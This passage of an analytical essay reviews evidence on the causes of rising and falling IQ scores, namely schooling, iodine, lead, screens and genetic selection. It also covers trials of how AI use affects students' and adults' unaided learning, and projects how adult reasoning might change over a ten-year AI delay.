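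Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How much does education improve intelligence?*, pooled results from 42 datasets covering more than 600,000 people. The size of the effect depended heavily on how the original researchers had measured it:

| What researchers compared | IQ points per extra year | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Children born just before and just after the cutoff date for starting school | 5.2 | Most children took the test at around age 10, and nobody has checked whether the gain lasts |
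| People educated before and after a law lengthened schooling | 2.1 | The result applies mainly to people who would have left early |
| People with similar early test scores and different amounts of later schooling | 1.2 | The early test measures ability imperfectly |

The last weakness may be serious. Suppose two teenagers both score 110, but one had a lucky day and would normally score 105. The other is more likely to go to university and will probably score higher in later life, even if university does nothing to raise her score. For this reason, *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect*, a 2024 paper, argues that the benefit of higher education is smaller than it looks and might not exist.

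Studies of changes in schooling laws give the most useful figure for forecasting, because these laws affect whole populations and most of the people studied were adults when tested, at an average age of 48. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no sign that the benefit faded with age. *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer’s disease* uses genetic variants linked to longer schooling as a kind of natural experiment and finds a similar gain of 0.16 standard deviations, or 2.4 IQ points, per year of schooling. But some of those variants may affect intelligence directly, which would distort the estimate.

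Studies disagree about which abilities schooling improves. Young Swedish men took their military tests on nearly random dates, so some had had more days of school than others. *The Effect of Schooling on Cognitive Skills* (Carlsson, Dahl and Rooth, 2012) used this variation and found that extra school days raised scores on vocabulary and technical knowledge tests but not on spatial and logic tests. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* followed 1,091 Scots from age 11 to age 70 and found that education was associated with better performance on particular skills but not with a higher general factor (g). But Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found that when laws lengthened schooling, scores rose at least as much on fluid tests as on crystallized ones. An extra year of school may change how people reason even if a few extra days don't.

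The benefit probably also shrinks as schooling gets longer. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob knew of no rigorous study of this, but Hegelund and colleagues report that in their earlier Danish research the benefit started to decline after upper-secondary school and was largest for people who scored low as children. In rich countries nearly everyone now finishes lower-secondary school, so most future increases in schooling would come at university, where the evidence of a benefit is weakest.

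### Nutrition and iodine

Better food is an obvious explanation for rising scores, because people grew taller over the same period. In Denmark the average height of conscripts rose from 175 cm for men born in 1940 to 180 cm for men born in 1980. Hegelund and colleagues found that the average score of each birth year had a correlation of 0.97 with average height and 0.99 with education. Height, education and family size together accounted for 99.6% of the variation in yearly average scores.

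Those yearly correlations are weak evidence of cause, because any two things that rise steadily for 40 years will be closely correlated. Hegelund and colleagues warn that the correlations cannot establish a cause. When they compared individual men, the correlation with test scores was 0.66 for education, 0.26 for height and only −0.06 for the number of siblings.

Median education in Denmark rose from 9 to 11 years over this period. Causal estimates put the gain at 2.1 to 3.7 points per year of schooling, so two extra years would add about 4 to 7 points, out of a total rise of 8.9. Schooling could therefore explain much of the rise, though far less than 99%.

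Height and test scores do not always move together. Eichelberger and colleagues found that later-born children in their small Zurich sample were taller at ages 9 and 14 but scored lower. They also cite research on Norwegian conscripts, whose height and scores rose in parallel between 1950 and 1990. Height rose mostly among the taller half, while scores rose mostly among the lower-scoring half. In Sweden, scores kept rising between 1980 and 1993 after height had levelled off. General nutrition may have mattered a lot earlier in the century, but it is a poor explanation for later gains in countries where people already ate well.

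The evidence for iodine is much stronger. The body needs iodine to make thyroid hormones, and a shortage early in pregnancy permanently damages the brain of the fetus. Food grown far from the sea often contains too little. Goitres (swollen thyroid glands) were very common around the Great Lakes, and some American recruits in the First World War could not button their uniforms because of them.

American companies began selling iodised salt in 1924. Feyrer, Politi and Weil (2013), in *The Cognitive Effects of Micronutrient Deficiency*, used goitre records from the First World War to identify the areas that lacked iodine. They then compared men from different areas who were born between 1920 and 1927 and joined the army in the Second World War. They did not have individual test scores, so they looked at which men went to the Air Forces, where the army sent higher scorers. In the areas with the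 least iodine, men born after iodised salt arrived were 2.5 to 8.7 percentage points more likely to go to the Air Forces.

From this, Feyrer and colleagues estimate that iodised salt raised IQ by about 15 points in the quarter of the population with the least iodine. Averaged over the whole country, that is nearly 4 points, or about a decade of the Flynn effect. The 15-point estimate is indirect and larger than most others. *Iodine and Mental Development of Children 5 Years Old and Under*, a meta-analysis, estimates the loss from deficiency at 7.4 points, though many of the studies it covers were small. *Eliminating Iodine Deficiency in China* reports a gap of 12.45 points between Chinese children in areas with too little iodine and those in areas with enough. Areas short of iodine are often remote and poor, which could account for part of that gap.

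The policy also did harm, because a sudden increase in iodine can make a long-deprived thyroid dangerously overactive. Feyrer and colleagues estimate that at least 10,000 Americans, mostly older people, died as a result between 1925 and 1942.

*Pre‐pregnancy iodized salt improved children's cognitive development in randomized trial in Ethiopia* (Mohammed, Marquis and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial in which randomly chosen districts received iodised salt early, while others waited for ordinary traders to supply it. Babies in the early districts scored 0.17 standard deviations higher on a test of cognitive development. That is about 2.5 points on an IQ scale, although the paper reports 4. Their language and movement scores were no better.

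The trial probably understates iodine's effect, because more than 90% of households in both groups were using some iodised salt by the time researchers visited. But the babies were only 2 to 13 months old, and tests at that age predict adult intelligence poorly.

China raised the share of its salt that was iodized from 30% to 96% between 1990 and 2000, according to Feyrer and colleagues. This is a reason to expect higher scores among Chinese adults born since the 1990s, though researchers have not measured that group's scores well. The gain would happen only once, because people who already get enough iodine don't benefit from more.

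### Infection, lead and smaller families

Infections can harm learning by causing anaemia, diverting energy from growth or keeping children out of school. Feyrer and colleagues cite Hoyt Bleakley's research on the early twentieth-century campaign against hookworm, an intestinal parasite, in the American South. Children in the affected areas later got more education and earned more, but this is not direct evidence that they reasoned better.

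Owen Ozier studied the effect of deworming on children's reasoning in *Exploiting Externalities to Estimate the Long-Term Effects of Early Childhood Deworming* (2018). A programme in Kenya treated schoolchildren for worms, which also reduced infection among babies living nearby. Ten years later, children who had been under one when treatment reached their communities did better on cognitive tests. The gain was equivalent to about 0.5 to 0.8 years of schooling.

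Lead damages the developing brain even in small amounts. Bruce Lanphear and colleagues pooled data on 1,333 children from several countries in *Low-Level Environmental Lead Exposure and Children's Intellectual Function* (2005). Children with 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood scored 3.9 points lower than children with 2.4, after the researchers adjusted for differences such as the mother's IQ. Poor housing could still explain part of the gap. But Feyrer and colleagues also cite a study of American army recruits in which greater exposure to lead from water pipes lowered scores. Studying the effect of pipes is a better test than simply comparing children, because families seldom chose where to live based on a town's plumbing.

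Changes in lead exposure do not explain the overall trend well. Exposure rose in the mid-twentieth century as more people drove cars that ran on leaded petrol, yet scores rose too. Rich countries then removed lead from petrol, which should have raised scores among people born from the 1980s onwards, just when scores in Norway were falling. Lead must have slowed the earlier rise, and removing it probably made the later fall smaller.

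Families also became smaller. First-born children score slightly higher than later-born ones on average, perhaps because parents have more time for them. In Norway the gap between first-born and second-born sons is about 2 points. Petter Kristensen and Tor Bjerkedal showed in *Explaining the Relation Between Birth Order and Intelligence* (2007) that second-born sons whose older sibling had died in infancy scored about as well as first-born sons. This suggests the gap comes from how children grow up rather than from pregnancy.

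If each child scores 2 points lower than the one before, three siblings average 2 points below the first-born and two siblings average 1 point below. A country that moved from three-child to two-child families would therefore gain only about 1 point. *The Effect of Paternal Age on Offspring Intelligence and Personality* cites Norwegian research in which the decline of large families explained part of the rise in scores. But the broader evidence is inconsistent. Hegelund and colleagues note that one meta-analysis found larger score gains where birth rates were higher.

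### How small causes could have large effects

Together, these causes might account for the whole rise in some countries, but they looked too weak to explain the largest gains. Among adults in rich countries, genes seem to account for around 75% of the differences in IQ, which leaves about 25% for everything else. On that assumption, a person whose surroundings are one standard deviation better than average should score only 7.5 points higher, or half a standard deviation (the square root of 0.25).

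Dutch conscripts gained 21 IQ points between 1952 and 1982. If better environments caused the whole gain, the average environment in 1982 would have to be 2.8 standard deviations above the 1952 average, which is better than what 99.7% of young men had in 1952. That is hard to believe, but genes cannot have changed enough in 30 years to explain the gain either.

The economist William Dickens and Flynn proposed a solution in *Heritability Estimates Versus Large Environmental Effects* (2001). In their basketball example, a boy who is slightly taller and quicker than his friends enjoys the game more, so he practises more. He then gets into the school team, where a coach improves him further. By 18 he is far better than his friends, mostly thanks to practice and coaching. But his genes led him to both, so a study of twins would attribute most of his advantage to genes. Surroundings can therefore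 have powerful effects that such studies count as genetic.

Dickens and Flynn added that people improve one another. When television made basketball popular, more children played and the general standard rose. Each player then had to pass and shoot better to keep up, which raised the standard again. Reasoning might spread in the same way. As more people work in offices and talk about abstract ideas at home, their colleagues and children get more practice too.

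A simplified version of this social multiplier is:

total rise = direct push ÷ (1 − m)

Here m is the number of points that each person gains when everyone else's average rises by one point. Suppose better schools directly add 0.1 points a year and m is two thirds. The first 0.1 leads to a further 0.067, which leads to another 0.044, and so on. The total is 0.3 points a year, the average rate at which scores rose in the twentieth century.

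The multiplier also affects how to read the causal studies. Brinch and Galloway compared municipalities with and without the reform. If better-educated young men also raised standards in neighbouring areas, this comparison would miss that benefit. Education's effect on a whole country could therefore be larger than the effect measured between municipalities.

According to Wänström and colleagues, Pietschnig and Voracek's meta-analysis found that the two best-supported explanations of the Flynn effect were the social multiplier and life history theory. Life history theory holds that people who grow up safer and healthier have fewer children and invest more in developing their abilities. But nobody has measured m for reasoning directly. With a large enough m, the model can turn almost any small cause into a rise of almost any size, so it offers a possible explanation of the rise but doesn't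 prove that the rise happened that way.

The model is less encouraging for a forecast than it may seem, because the total gain levels off when the direct push stops growing. If the push weakens, the multiplier enlarges the loss. With the same m, a direct loss of 0.05 points a year becomes a total loss of 0.15.

### Why gains stopped and scores fell

The simplest explanation for the end of the rise is that its causes, such as better food and longer schooling, stopped adding to scores. This fits Denmark, where gains shrank in every decade and the lowest scorers had improved most. But Andrzejewski and colleagues point out that this explains a plateau much more easily than a fall. For scores to fall, something must have become worse or the tests must have become less fair.

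Some declines come partly from changes in testing. In an earlier study of Danish conscripts, Hegelund and two colleagues attributed the recent fall mainly to the move from paper to computers and to changes in who took the test, including a growing number of exemptions. The exemptions are a puzzling cause, however, because they should have raised the average. The study found no contribution from migration, genetic selection or new mutations passed on by older parents.

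Schools may also have stopped teaching some of what the tests measure. The review *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries* cites Norwegian research that attributes the fall in arithmetic scores to digital tools. It also links the Danish pattern of gains among low scorers to a school system that concentrates on weaker students. Such a system could raise the average for decades while doing little for the strongest students.

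Flynn and the British educational researcher Michael Shayer found possible signs of this in tests based on Jean Piaget's stages of development. The blog Conversable Economist (2019) quotes their conclusion that large losses at the "formal" level, where people reason about abstractions, may accompany gains at the level below. This combination would weaken the trend argument even if the average held steady.

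Curriculum changes may have lowered scores, but this is still a plausible guess based on timing. To test it, researchers would need a change staggered like the Norwegian school reform, with some areas dropping written calculation or difficult texts years before others.

There is slightly better evidence that reading raises scores. Stuart Ritchie, Timothy Bates and Robert Plomin followed 1,890 pairs of identical twins in *Does Learning to Read Improve Intelligence?* (2015). The twin who read better at one age tended to score higher on later intelligence tests, including tests without words. Identical twins share their genes and their home, so neither can explain the difference. But a good teacher or an illness could have affected both reading and intelligence in one twin, and Ritchie and Tucker-Drob cite another study that casts doubt on the effect. If the effect is real, the recent fall in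 teenagers' reading scores could weaken their reasoning, but nobody has a good estimate of how much.

The evidence on screens depends on what people watch or do, and on what they would have done otherwise:

- Øystein Hernæs, Simen Markussen and Knut Røed, in *Television, Cognitive Ability, and High School Completion* (2019), compared Norwegian areas that got cable television at different times. Boys with more exposure to commercial channels scored lower on the conscript test, apparently because light entertainment replaced more demanding activities.
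- Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro, in *Preschool Television Viewing and Adolescent Test Scores* (2008), used the staggered arrival of television in American cities in the 1940s and 1950s. They found no harm, and perhaps a very small benefit.
- Ofer Malamud and Cristian Pop-Eleches, in *Home Computer Use and the Development of Human Capital* (2011), studied poor Romanian families who had just qualified or just failed to qualify for a computer voucher. Children in families with a voucher got worse grades at school but did somewhat better on a test of pattern puzzles.

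The Norwegian study is the most relevant because it covers the same test and some of the same generation whose scores fell. Smartphones cannot have started that fall, which began with men born in the late 1970s, who took the test about ten years before the first iPhone. Phones could still have contributed to later declines. A study of school phone bans in England found small improvements, mainly among weaker students, while one in Sweden found none.

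Migration probably accounts for part of the fall in adult literacy in some countries. But it cannot explain a fall in scores between Norwegian brothers, and the Danish researchers found no effect of migration.

Genetic selection would lower test scores if people with genes that favour high scores had fewer children. Some researchers have offered this as an explanation for Finland's decline. Augustine Kong and colleagues estimated the size of this selection in Iceland in *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment* (2017). They combined many genetic variants linked to longer schooling into a genetic score for each of about 130,000 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990. People with higher genetic scores tended to have fewer children and to have them later, so the average genetic score slowly fell.

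Kong and colleagues estimated that the measured variants were lowering average IQ by about 0.004 points a year. Their score captured only part of the relevant genetic differences, and the full effect could be as large as 0.03 points a year. The yearly changes compare as follows:

| Change | IQ points a year |
|---|---|
| Genetic selection in Iceland, measured variants | −0.004 |
| Genetic selection in Iceland, highest estimate | −0.03 |
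| Fall among Norwegian conscripts | about −0.2 |
| Fall in German students' figural reasoning | about −0.5 |
| Average rise in the twentieth century | about +0.3 |

Even the highest estimate of selection's effect is about a seventh of the Norwegian fall and a tenth of the earlier rise. Over a 30-year delay, selection would lower scores by between 0.1 and 0.9 points. It might matter over several centuries if nothing else changed, but it is too slow to explain what has happened since the 1990s.

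### Which causes still have room to act

The changes that raised scores have mostly had their effect in rich countries but are still under way in poorer ones. Most of the suspected causes of decline depend on choices that governments, schools and families could change.

| Cause | Evidence that it affects scores | Rich countries | Poorer countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| More schooling | Strong | Largely used up below university | Much still to come |
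| Iodine | Strong | Used up, but deficiency can return | Partly still to come |
| Better general nutrition | Moderate | Largely used up | Still to come |
| Less infection | Moderate | Largely used up | Still to come |
| Less lead | Fairly strong | Largely used up | Still to come |
| Smaller families | Moderate, for a small effect | Used up | Still to come where families are large |
| Changed curricula | Weak | Reversible | Depends on policy |
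| Less reading | Weak to moderate | Reversible | Uncertain |
| Screens | Mixed | Partly reversible | Exposure is still growing |
| Migration | No effect found in Norway or Denmark | Depends on policy | Little studied |
| Genetic selection | Moderate, for a tiny effect | Continuing, and hard to reverse | Little studied |

Poorer countries have considerable room for improvement. Feyrer and colleagues cite a 2012 estimate that 1.9 billion people get too little iodine, including 241 million school-age children. In *The Toxic Truth* (2020), UNICEF and the environmental group Pure Earth estimated that about a third of the world's children have harmful amounts of lead in their blood, most of them in poorer countries.

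Over one generation, a poor country might add three years to the average person's schooling and provide iodine to the quarter of its people who lack it. If each year of schooling raises a person's score by 2.1 points, and iodine raises it by 7.4 points in those who lacked it, the country's average would rise by about 8 points. A rich country that added half a year of university to the average person's education, at 1.2 points a year, would gain 0.6 points. The poor country's gain would be smaller if the new schooling were poor, and larger if the social multiplier is strong.

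Neither country would get these gains just by waiting, because somebody has to build the schools, iodise the salt and remove the lead. Progress can also reverse. In 2011, researchers found that many teenage girls in Britain were mildly iodine deficient, although the country had considered the problem solved.

Iodine, lead and infection matter most before birth or in early childhood, so a programme that begins this year will not affect the reasoning of adults until the mid-2040s. A delay of five or ten years would be too short to benefit from any new programme. Adult reasoning could still improve during the delay because of programmes that began decades ago, as it probably will in China.

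Extending a past trend in a straight line assumes that its causes will continue at the same strength. In Norway, scores rose by about 0.2 points a year among men born in the 1950s. At that rate, men born in 1991 would have scored about 3 points higher than men born in 1975. They actually scored between 3 and 4 points lower, so the projection would have been off by almost 7 points.

Projecting the recent falls forward would be just as unsafe. If commercial television, less reading or easier lessons lowered scores, different habits and lessons could raise them again. A forecast of scores over the length of a delay therefore has to include what will happen to schools, health and daily life in the countries that will make the decisions. In the United States, most of the old causes of improvement can do little more to raise scores, while China may still gain from iodine and longer schooling as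 younger generations replace older ones. The forecast must also account for the AI tools that students and workers already use every week.

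## What AI use does to human reasoning

People usually do better work while using AI. How well they later do on their own depends largely on whether the AI explained the work or did it for them. Randomised trials, which assign AI access by chance, have found both gains and losses in unaided performance. Most of these trials lasted from a few minutes to a few weeks, so they can't show how years of use affect reasoning.

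More than a billion people would keep using today's AI during a ten-year delay, with students asking chatbots for answers and adults asking them for advice. If this makes people worse at thinking for themselves, it could offset some of the improvement that the trend argument depends on. It could also make them better at it, which would add a source of gains that didn't exist in the twentieth century.

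### Performance with AI and ability without it

A student who hands in a good essay written with a chatbot may have learned a lot or nothing. To find out, researchers have to test the student later without AI and compare the score with the scores of students who never had access to it.

*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten studies of programming courses, with 1,069 learners. Learners who could use AI in the exam scored 0.76 standard deviations above the control group, while those who could not scored 0.06 below it, which is indistinguishable from no effect. Only three of the studies allowed AI in the exam, so the 0.76 figure is rough.

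Not every review separates performance from learning. *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (2026) criticises a meta-analysis of 69 studies that set out to measure learning but reported a gain of 0.7 SDs in "academic performance".

AI users may mistake how well they perform with AI for their own ability. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), 111 people played a board game with help from an AI and another 100 played without it. The helped group finished that round with 27 of the 64 discs, against 22 for the others. They had no reliable advantage once the AI was gone, but they still rated their own success higher.

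### Trials that found losses

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) reports a trial with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. The students practised mathematics in four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023 (PsyPost, *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*). Some classes had a plain GPT-4 chatbot, some had a tutor version that gave hints and withheld answers, and the rest had no AI.

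The plain chatbot raised students' performance during practice by 48%. On the following exam, taken without AI, those students scored 17% lower than students who had never had the chatbot, a loss of about 0.19 SDs. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, suggests that they had used it as a "crutch". Students with the tutor version scored about the same as the control group, so withholding answers prevented the harm but did not improve their unaided mathematics. The exam covered the topics students had just practised, so it shows that some learned less of that material, but not whether they reasoned worse in general.

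*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three newer experiments with a stronger model, GPT-5, and 1,222 Americans recruited online. In the first two, participants solved fraction problems, and some participants had help from an AI that already had the answers. The researchers then took the AI away without warning and set three more problems.

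In the first experiment, the AI group solved 57% of those problems and the control group 74%. But the researchers had excluded people who solved too few of the earlier problems, and weak performers in the AI group could avoid exclusion by copying answers. The second experiment based exclusions on a test taken before the AI was available, and the gap shrank, with the AI group solving 71% and the control group 77%. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, the AI group scored 76% and the control group 89%.

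The AI users had missed some practice, and they may have lost patience with working alone, since they also skipped significantly more problems in two of the three experiments. No participant earned more for a correct answer. Fifteen minutes with a chatbot is very unlikely to have destroyed anyone's ability to subtract fractions. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately, so the effect could have worn off within an hour.

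Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, used logic puzzles, which are closer to general reasoning. They varied the cost of asking an AI for help, and people asked more often when it cost less. Those who asked did worse once the AI was gone, while those who put more effort into solving puzzles themselves improved more. However, people who find puzzles hard are also more likely to ask for help, which may partly explain their worse results.

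### Trials that found gains

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that AI helped students learn. They gave 211 American undergraduates, only some of whom could use AI, up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, those with access scored 0.28 SDs higher. A week later they were still 0.21 SDs ahead, although a difference that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. Some students broke the rules during the first test, which may explain about a fifth of the first gain, but nobody did so during the second.

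The students with AI spent less time writing and more time reading and searching. Both groups worked for about the same total time, because there was little else to do in the laboratory. At home, a student might use AI to finish early. Contractor and Reyes therefore do not claim that widespread use of AI will raise learning overall.

A pooled analysis of 14 other trials with students found an average gain of 0.19 SDs on tests taken without AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.08 to 0.29. Two of the larger trials were in poor countries. In Sierra Leone, mathematics classes that used Google's Gemini in half their lessons for eight weeks gained 0.26 SDs. In Nigeria, secondary students who practised English with a chatbot gained 0.21 SDs on their school's regular exam. If such results hold up, AI could add to the improvements that poorer countries can still expect from better schooling and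 health.

| Experiment | Unaided result compared with no AI, in SDs |
|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, plain chatbot | −0.19 |
| Bastani and colleagues, tutor that withheld answers | −0.01 |
| Liu and colleagues, fractions (second experiment) | −0.20 |
| Liu and colleagues, reading | −0.42 |
| Contractor and Reyes, one week later | +0.21 |
| Fourteen student trials pooled by Contractor and Reyes | +0.19 |

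Part of the disagreement comes from how people used the AI. In the second fractions experiment, people who mostly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group. People chose how to use the AI, so the more motivated ones may simply have preferred hints. But Contractor and Reyes found six experiments in which researchers randomly assigned some learners to do more of the thinking themselves, for example by making them take notes. Later test scores improved in four of the six, by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations.

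### What students do on their own

Trials cannot show how students use AI when nobody is guiding them. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) looks for signs of this unguided use in ten years of records from an online mathematics platform. It compares word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require moving points on a graph. In the nearly three years after ChatGPT appeared, the time spent on word problems relative to graph problems fell by 27% among college students and 31% among high school students. In supervised tests, where students could not easily use AI, response times did not diverge in this way.

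In supervised tests, students' odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25% relative to graph problems. A student who would otherwise have got 60% of word problems right would get about 53% right. The fall in odds could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 44%, and the researchers could not see which students had used AI.

The largest reported harm comes from a county in central China. In *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026) followed 26,811 secondary students for up to 30 months, as the share using AI rose from almost none to about 80%. They compared how each student's results changed after the student started using AI with the results of students who never used it. After six months, the AI users scored 18% higher on homework and finished each assignment in 45 minutes instead of 64, but they scored 20% lower on monthly closed-book exams.

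About 81% of the users did their homework so quickly and well that they had probably handed most of it to the AI. These students accounted for most of the loss. Users who spent as long on homework as other students got similar exam results.

Losing interest in school might lead a student both to start using AI and to fall behind. Strömberg and colleagues reply that only five students who did not use AI had a fall of more than 20% in six months, so a coincidence is unlikely to explain the whole effect. The size of the effect is less certain, partly because students had to report when they first used AI, sometimes years later. The loss is also about 0.7 SDs in a single subject, more than three times what Bastani and colleagues found, although the two losses are similar as percentages.

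AI users scored only 5% to 7% lower on average on university and high school entrance exams, which cover several years of work. The study's much higher figures of 18% and 24% apply to students who had used AI for at least two years. Few students had started that early, and those who had were using weaker tools.

The harm also seems to be shrinking. Five months of use lowered exam scores by about 25% in early 2023 but only about 16% by mid-2025, so students or teachers may be adapting. *The 50 Percent Problem*, an essay by a critic of AI in schools, warns that AI agents could reverse this progress because they can complete whole assignments with even less effort from the student.

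### AI use in PISA

The OECD reports that in PISA 2025, students who did not use AI to draft their assignments outscored those who did. Students who used chatbots for tasks such as summarising texts also had lower science scores. But among frequent users who turned to AI to help them learn, those taught to assess its output tended to do better than those who were not.

Neither pattern shows that AI use changed anyone's scores. Students who already struggle with writing have more reason to let a chatbot draft for them. Education International's *New PISA report reveals decline in student performance amid chronic teacher shortage* (2026) points out that students who avoid chatbots are also more likely to seek help, so they may be more engaged to begin with. Schools that teach students to check AI output may be better in other ways, and stronger students may remember more of what they were taught.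 PISA tested each student only once, so it cannot show whether a student's scores changed after they started using AI. The fall in reading also began years before chatbots appeared.

### Working adults, brain recordings and surveys

Experienced adults will make most of the decisions about advanced AI in the next decade, but there is much less evidence about them than about students. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a study of doctors who examined patients' bowels for growths that can turn into cancer. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found growths 28.4% of the time before their clinics introduced AI and 22.4% of the time afterwards. The rate may have fallen because the doctors had come to rely on the AI, but changes in patients or workloads could also explain it.

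Contractor and Reyes cite experiments with mixed results in other professions. Programmers who used AI to learn an unfamiliar tool did much worse on a later test without AI. An AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers, but not of junior ones. Perhaps people need to know a field well before they can learn from an AI's draft.

Brain recordings have attracted more attention than they deserve. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT recorded the electrical brain activity of 54 people while they wrote essays. Those using ChatGPT showed weaker connections between brain regions and remembered less of what they had written. But people who hand over most of the work should show less mental activity while doing it. To show lasting harm, researchers would have to find that the same people later think worse without AI, and only 18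 people came back for the session that could have tested this.

Surveys are even weaker evidence. University of Maine at Presque Isle's *Highly-Cited “AI Erodes Critical Thinking” Study Appears To Be AI Generated Slop* relays a critique of a survey that asked people about their critical thinking but didn't test it. People who worry about AI may report that it has made them think less even if it hasn't.

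### AI as an aid to judgment

AI can also help people with the kinds of judgment that the trend argument is about. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues With AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then responded to that evidence in a short conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average and was still lower two months later. Belief in unrelated conspiracy theories also fell slightly, which suggests that some people had become more sceptical in general. In a 2025 follow-up, Esther Boissin and colleagues found a similar effect when people thought they were talking to a human expert.

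In 2026, Costello and colleagues reported that GPT-4o could also raise people's belief in a conspiracy theory when told to argue for it, by about as much as it could lower that belief when told to argue against it. Whether such conversations improve people's beliefs therefore depends on who instructs the AI.

AI may also help groups agree. In *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues trained a model to read the opinions of a small group and draft a statement that all the members could support. People preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided after the process. The mediators were ordinary participants, so skilled professionals might have done better.

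In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues gave 991 people either a GPT-4 assistant or a much weaker model to help them make forecasts. Those with the stronger assistant made forecasts roughly a quarter more accurate. Even an assistant designed to be overconfident helped, so part of the benefit may come from having something to discuss a question with.

The forecasting and mediation experiments measured how well people did while using AI. They did not test whether people later forecast or deliberated better alone. This hardly matters for many decisions, because officials will have AI to help them, but it matters a great deal when they have to decide whether an AI system is safe. They cannot simply trust the system they are judging, and other AI systems may share its faults, so somebody needs to be able to check the reasoning without AI.

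### What can be projected over ten years

Short experiments don't measure how AI use changes reasoning from year to year, so their results can't be extrapolated to a decade. The losses that Liu and colleagues found after 15 minutes might fade by the next day or build up over years of daily use. The gains in the student trials came from learning particular subjects, and nobody has shown that they improve reasoning in general.

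Newer models add to the uncertainty. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no significant difference between the effects of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. This is some reason to think that earlier results still apply, but it didn't compare any later models. Even if a delay stopped companies from building more capable models, they could still turn existing ones into products that do more of people's work.

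Students who hand their work to AI will probably learn less from it, since randomised trials and records of ordinary use both suggest this. The effect on a whole population depends on how many students do so. Suppose that handing over the work lowers a student's results by 0.2 SDs and that using AI as a tutor raises them by 0.2, both within the range of the trials. If 80% of students hand over their work and the rest use AI as a tutor, the average falls by 0.12 SDs, and if the shares are reversed, it rises by the same amount. Schools can influence these shares, for instance by setting more exams without AI and choosing AI tutors that withhold answers, so the effect of today's AI during a delay would depend partly on what schools do.

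## How far adults and leaders could change during a delay

Most of the people who will be making decisions in ten years are already adults. Changes in young people's reasoning, including any caused by AI tools, affect the average adult score only as younger generations replace older ones, so that score would probably move by no more than a point or two during a ten-year delay. Yudkowsky and Soares, who want one of the longest delays, hope instead to create exceptionally intelligent people on purpose.

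### How one generation replaces another

The effect of older people dying and younger ones reaching adulthood, known as cohort replacement, is simple to calculate:

change in average = share of adults replaced × (average of those entering − average of those leaving)

Suppose a country has equal numbers of adults at every age from 20 to 80, and people keep the same score for life. Suppose also that average scores rose by 3 points per decade of birth until 1976 and have been flat for people born since. If people born since 1976 average 100, the oldest adults in 2026, born in 1946, average 91.

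By 2036, people born between 2006 and 2016, who average 100, have replaced those in the group born between 1946 and 1956, who averaged 92.5. This sixth of the adults scores 7.5 points higher than the people they replaced, so the overall average has risen by 1.25 points.

The adult average can therefore keep rising for years after scores among the young have stopped rising, but each decade adds less. Those who leave between 2036 and 2046 average 95.5, and replacing them raises the adult average by 0.75 points. The following decade adds 0.25 points. By 2056 everyone born before 1976 has left, and the rise ends after a total gain of 2.25 points.

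A gain of 1.25 points is about a quarter of what children gain by taking the same test twice. If only half of the twentieth-century rise reflected real ability, the real gain over the decade would be about 0.6 points.

The result also depends on the assumption that young people's scores have stayed flat, when in several rich countries they have recently fallen. The table shows how the adult average would change on different assumptions about people born after 1976:

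| Scores of people born after 1976 | 2026–2036 | 2036–2046 | 2046–2056 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep rising by 3 points a decade | +3.0 | +3.0 | +3.0 | +9.0 |
| Stay flat | +1.25 | +0.75 | +0.25 | +2.25 |
| Fall by 1 point a decade | +0.7 | 0 | −0.7 | 0 |
| Fall by 2 points a decade | +0.1 | −0.75 | −1.6 | −2.25 |

The last row uses roughly the rate at which Norwegian conscripts' scores fell. At that rate, today's 20-year-olds score about as low as people now reaching 80, so replacing the older group with the younger barely changes the average, and a longer delay lowers it.

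An ageing population would lower the average slightly, because people do not keep the same score for life. Suppose that age alone makes people over 60 score 10 points lower than younger adults on unfamiliar puzzles. If their share of the adult population grew by 5 percentage points over the decade, the average would fall by 0.5 points, cancelling two fifths of the gain in the flat case. The loss would be much smaller on tests of vocabulary and knowledge.

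Even if falling birth rates made the group entering adulthood 40% smaller than the group leaving, the average in the flat case would still rise by about 1.2 points, because most of the gain comes from the loss of the lowest-scoring cohorts.

### Future leaders have already taken the tests

Senior officials, company directors and heads of research are mostly middle-aged or older, so their generation's test scores are known long before they take charge. People who will be between 47 and 60 in 2056 belong to the cohorts PISA tested at age 15 between 2012 and 2025. On average, the youngest of them scored 35 points lower in reading than the oldest, about a third of a standard deviation.

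They may have caught up since, as some Finns and Norwegians seem to have done by age 30. Leaders are also not a random sample of their generation. The strongest students declined less than the average, so countries will still have plenty of strong readers to choose leaders from.

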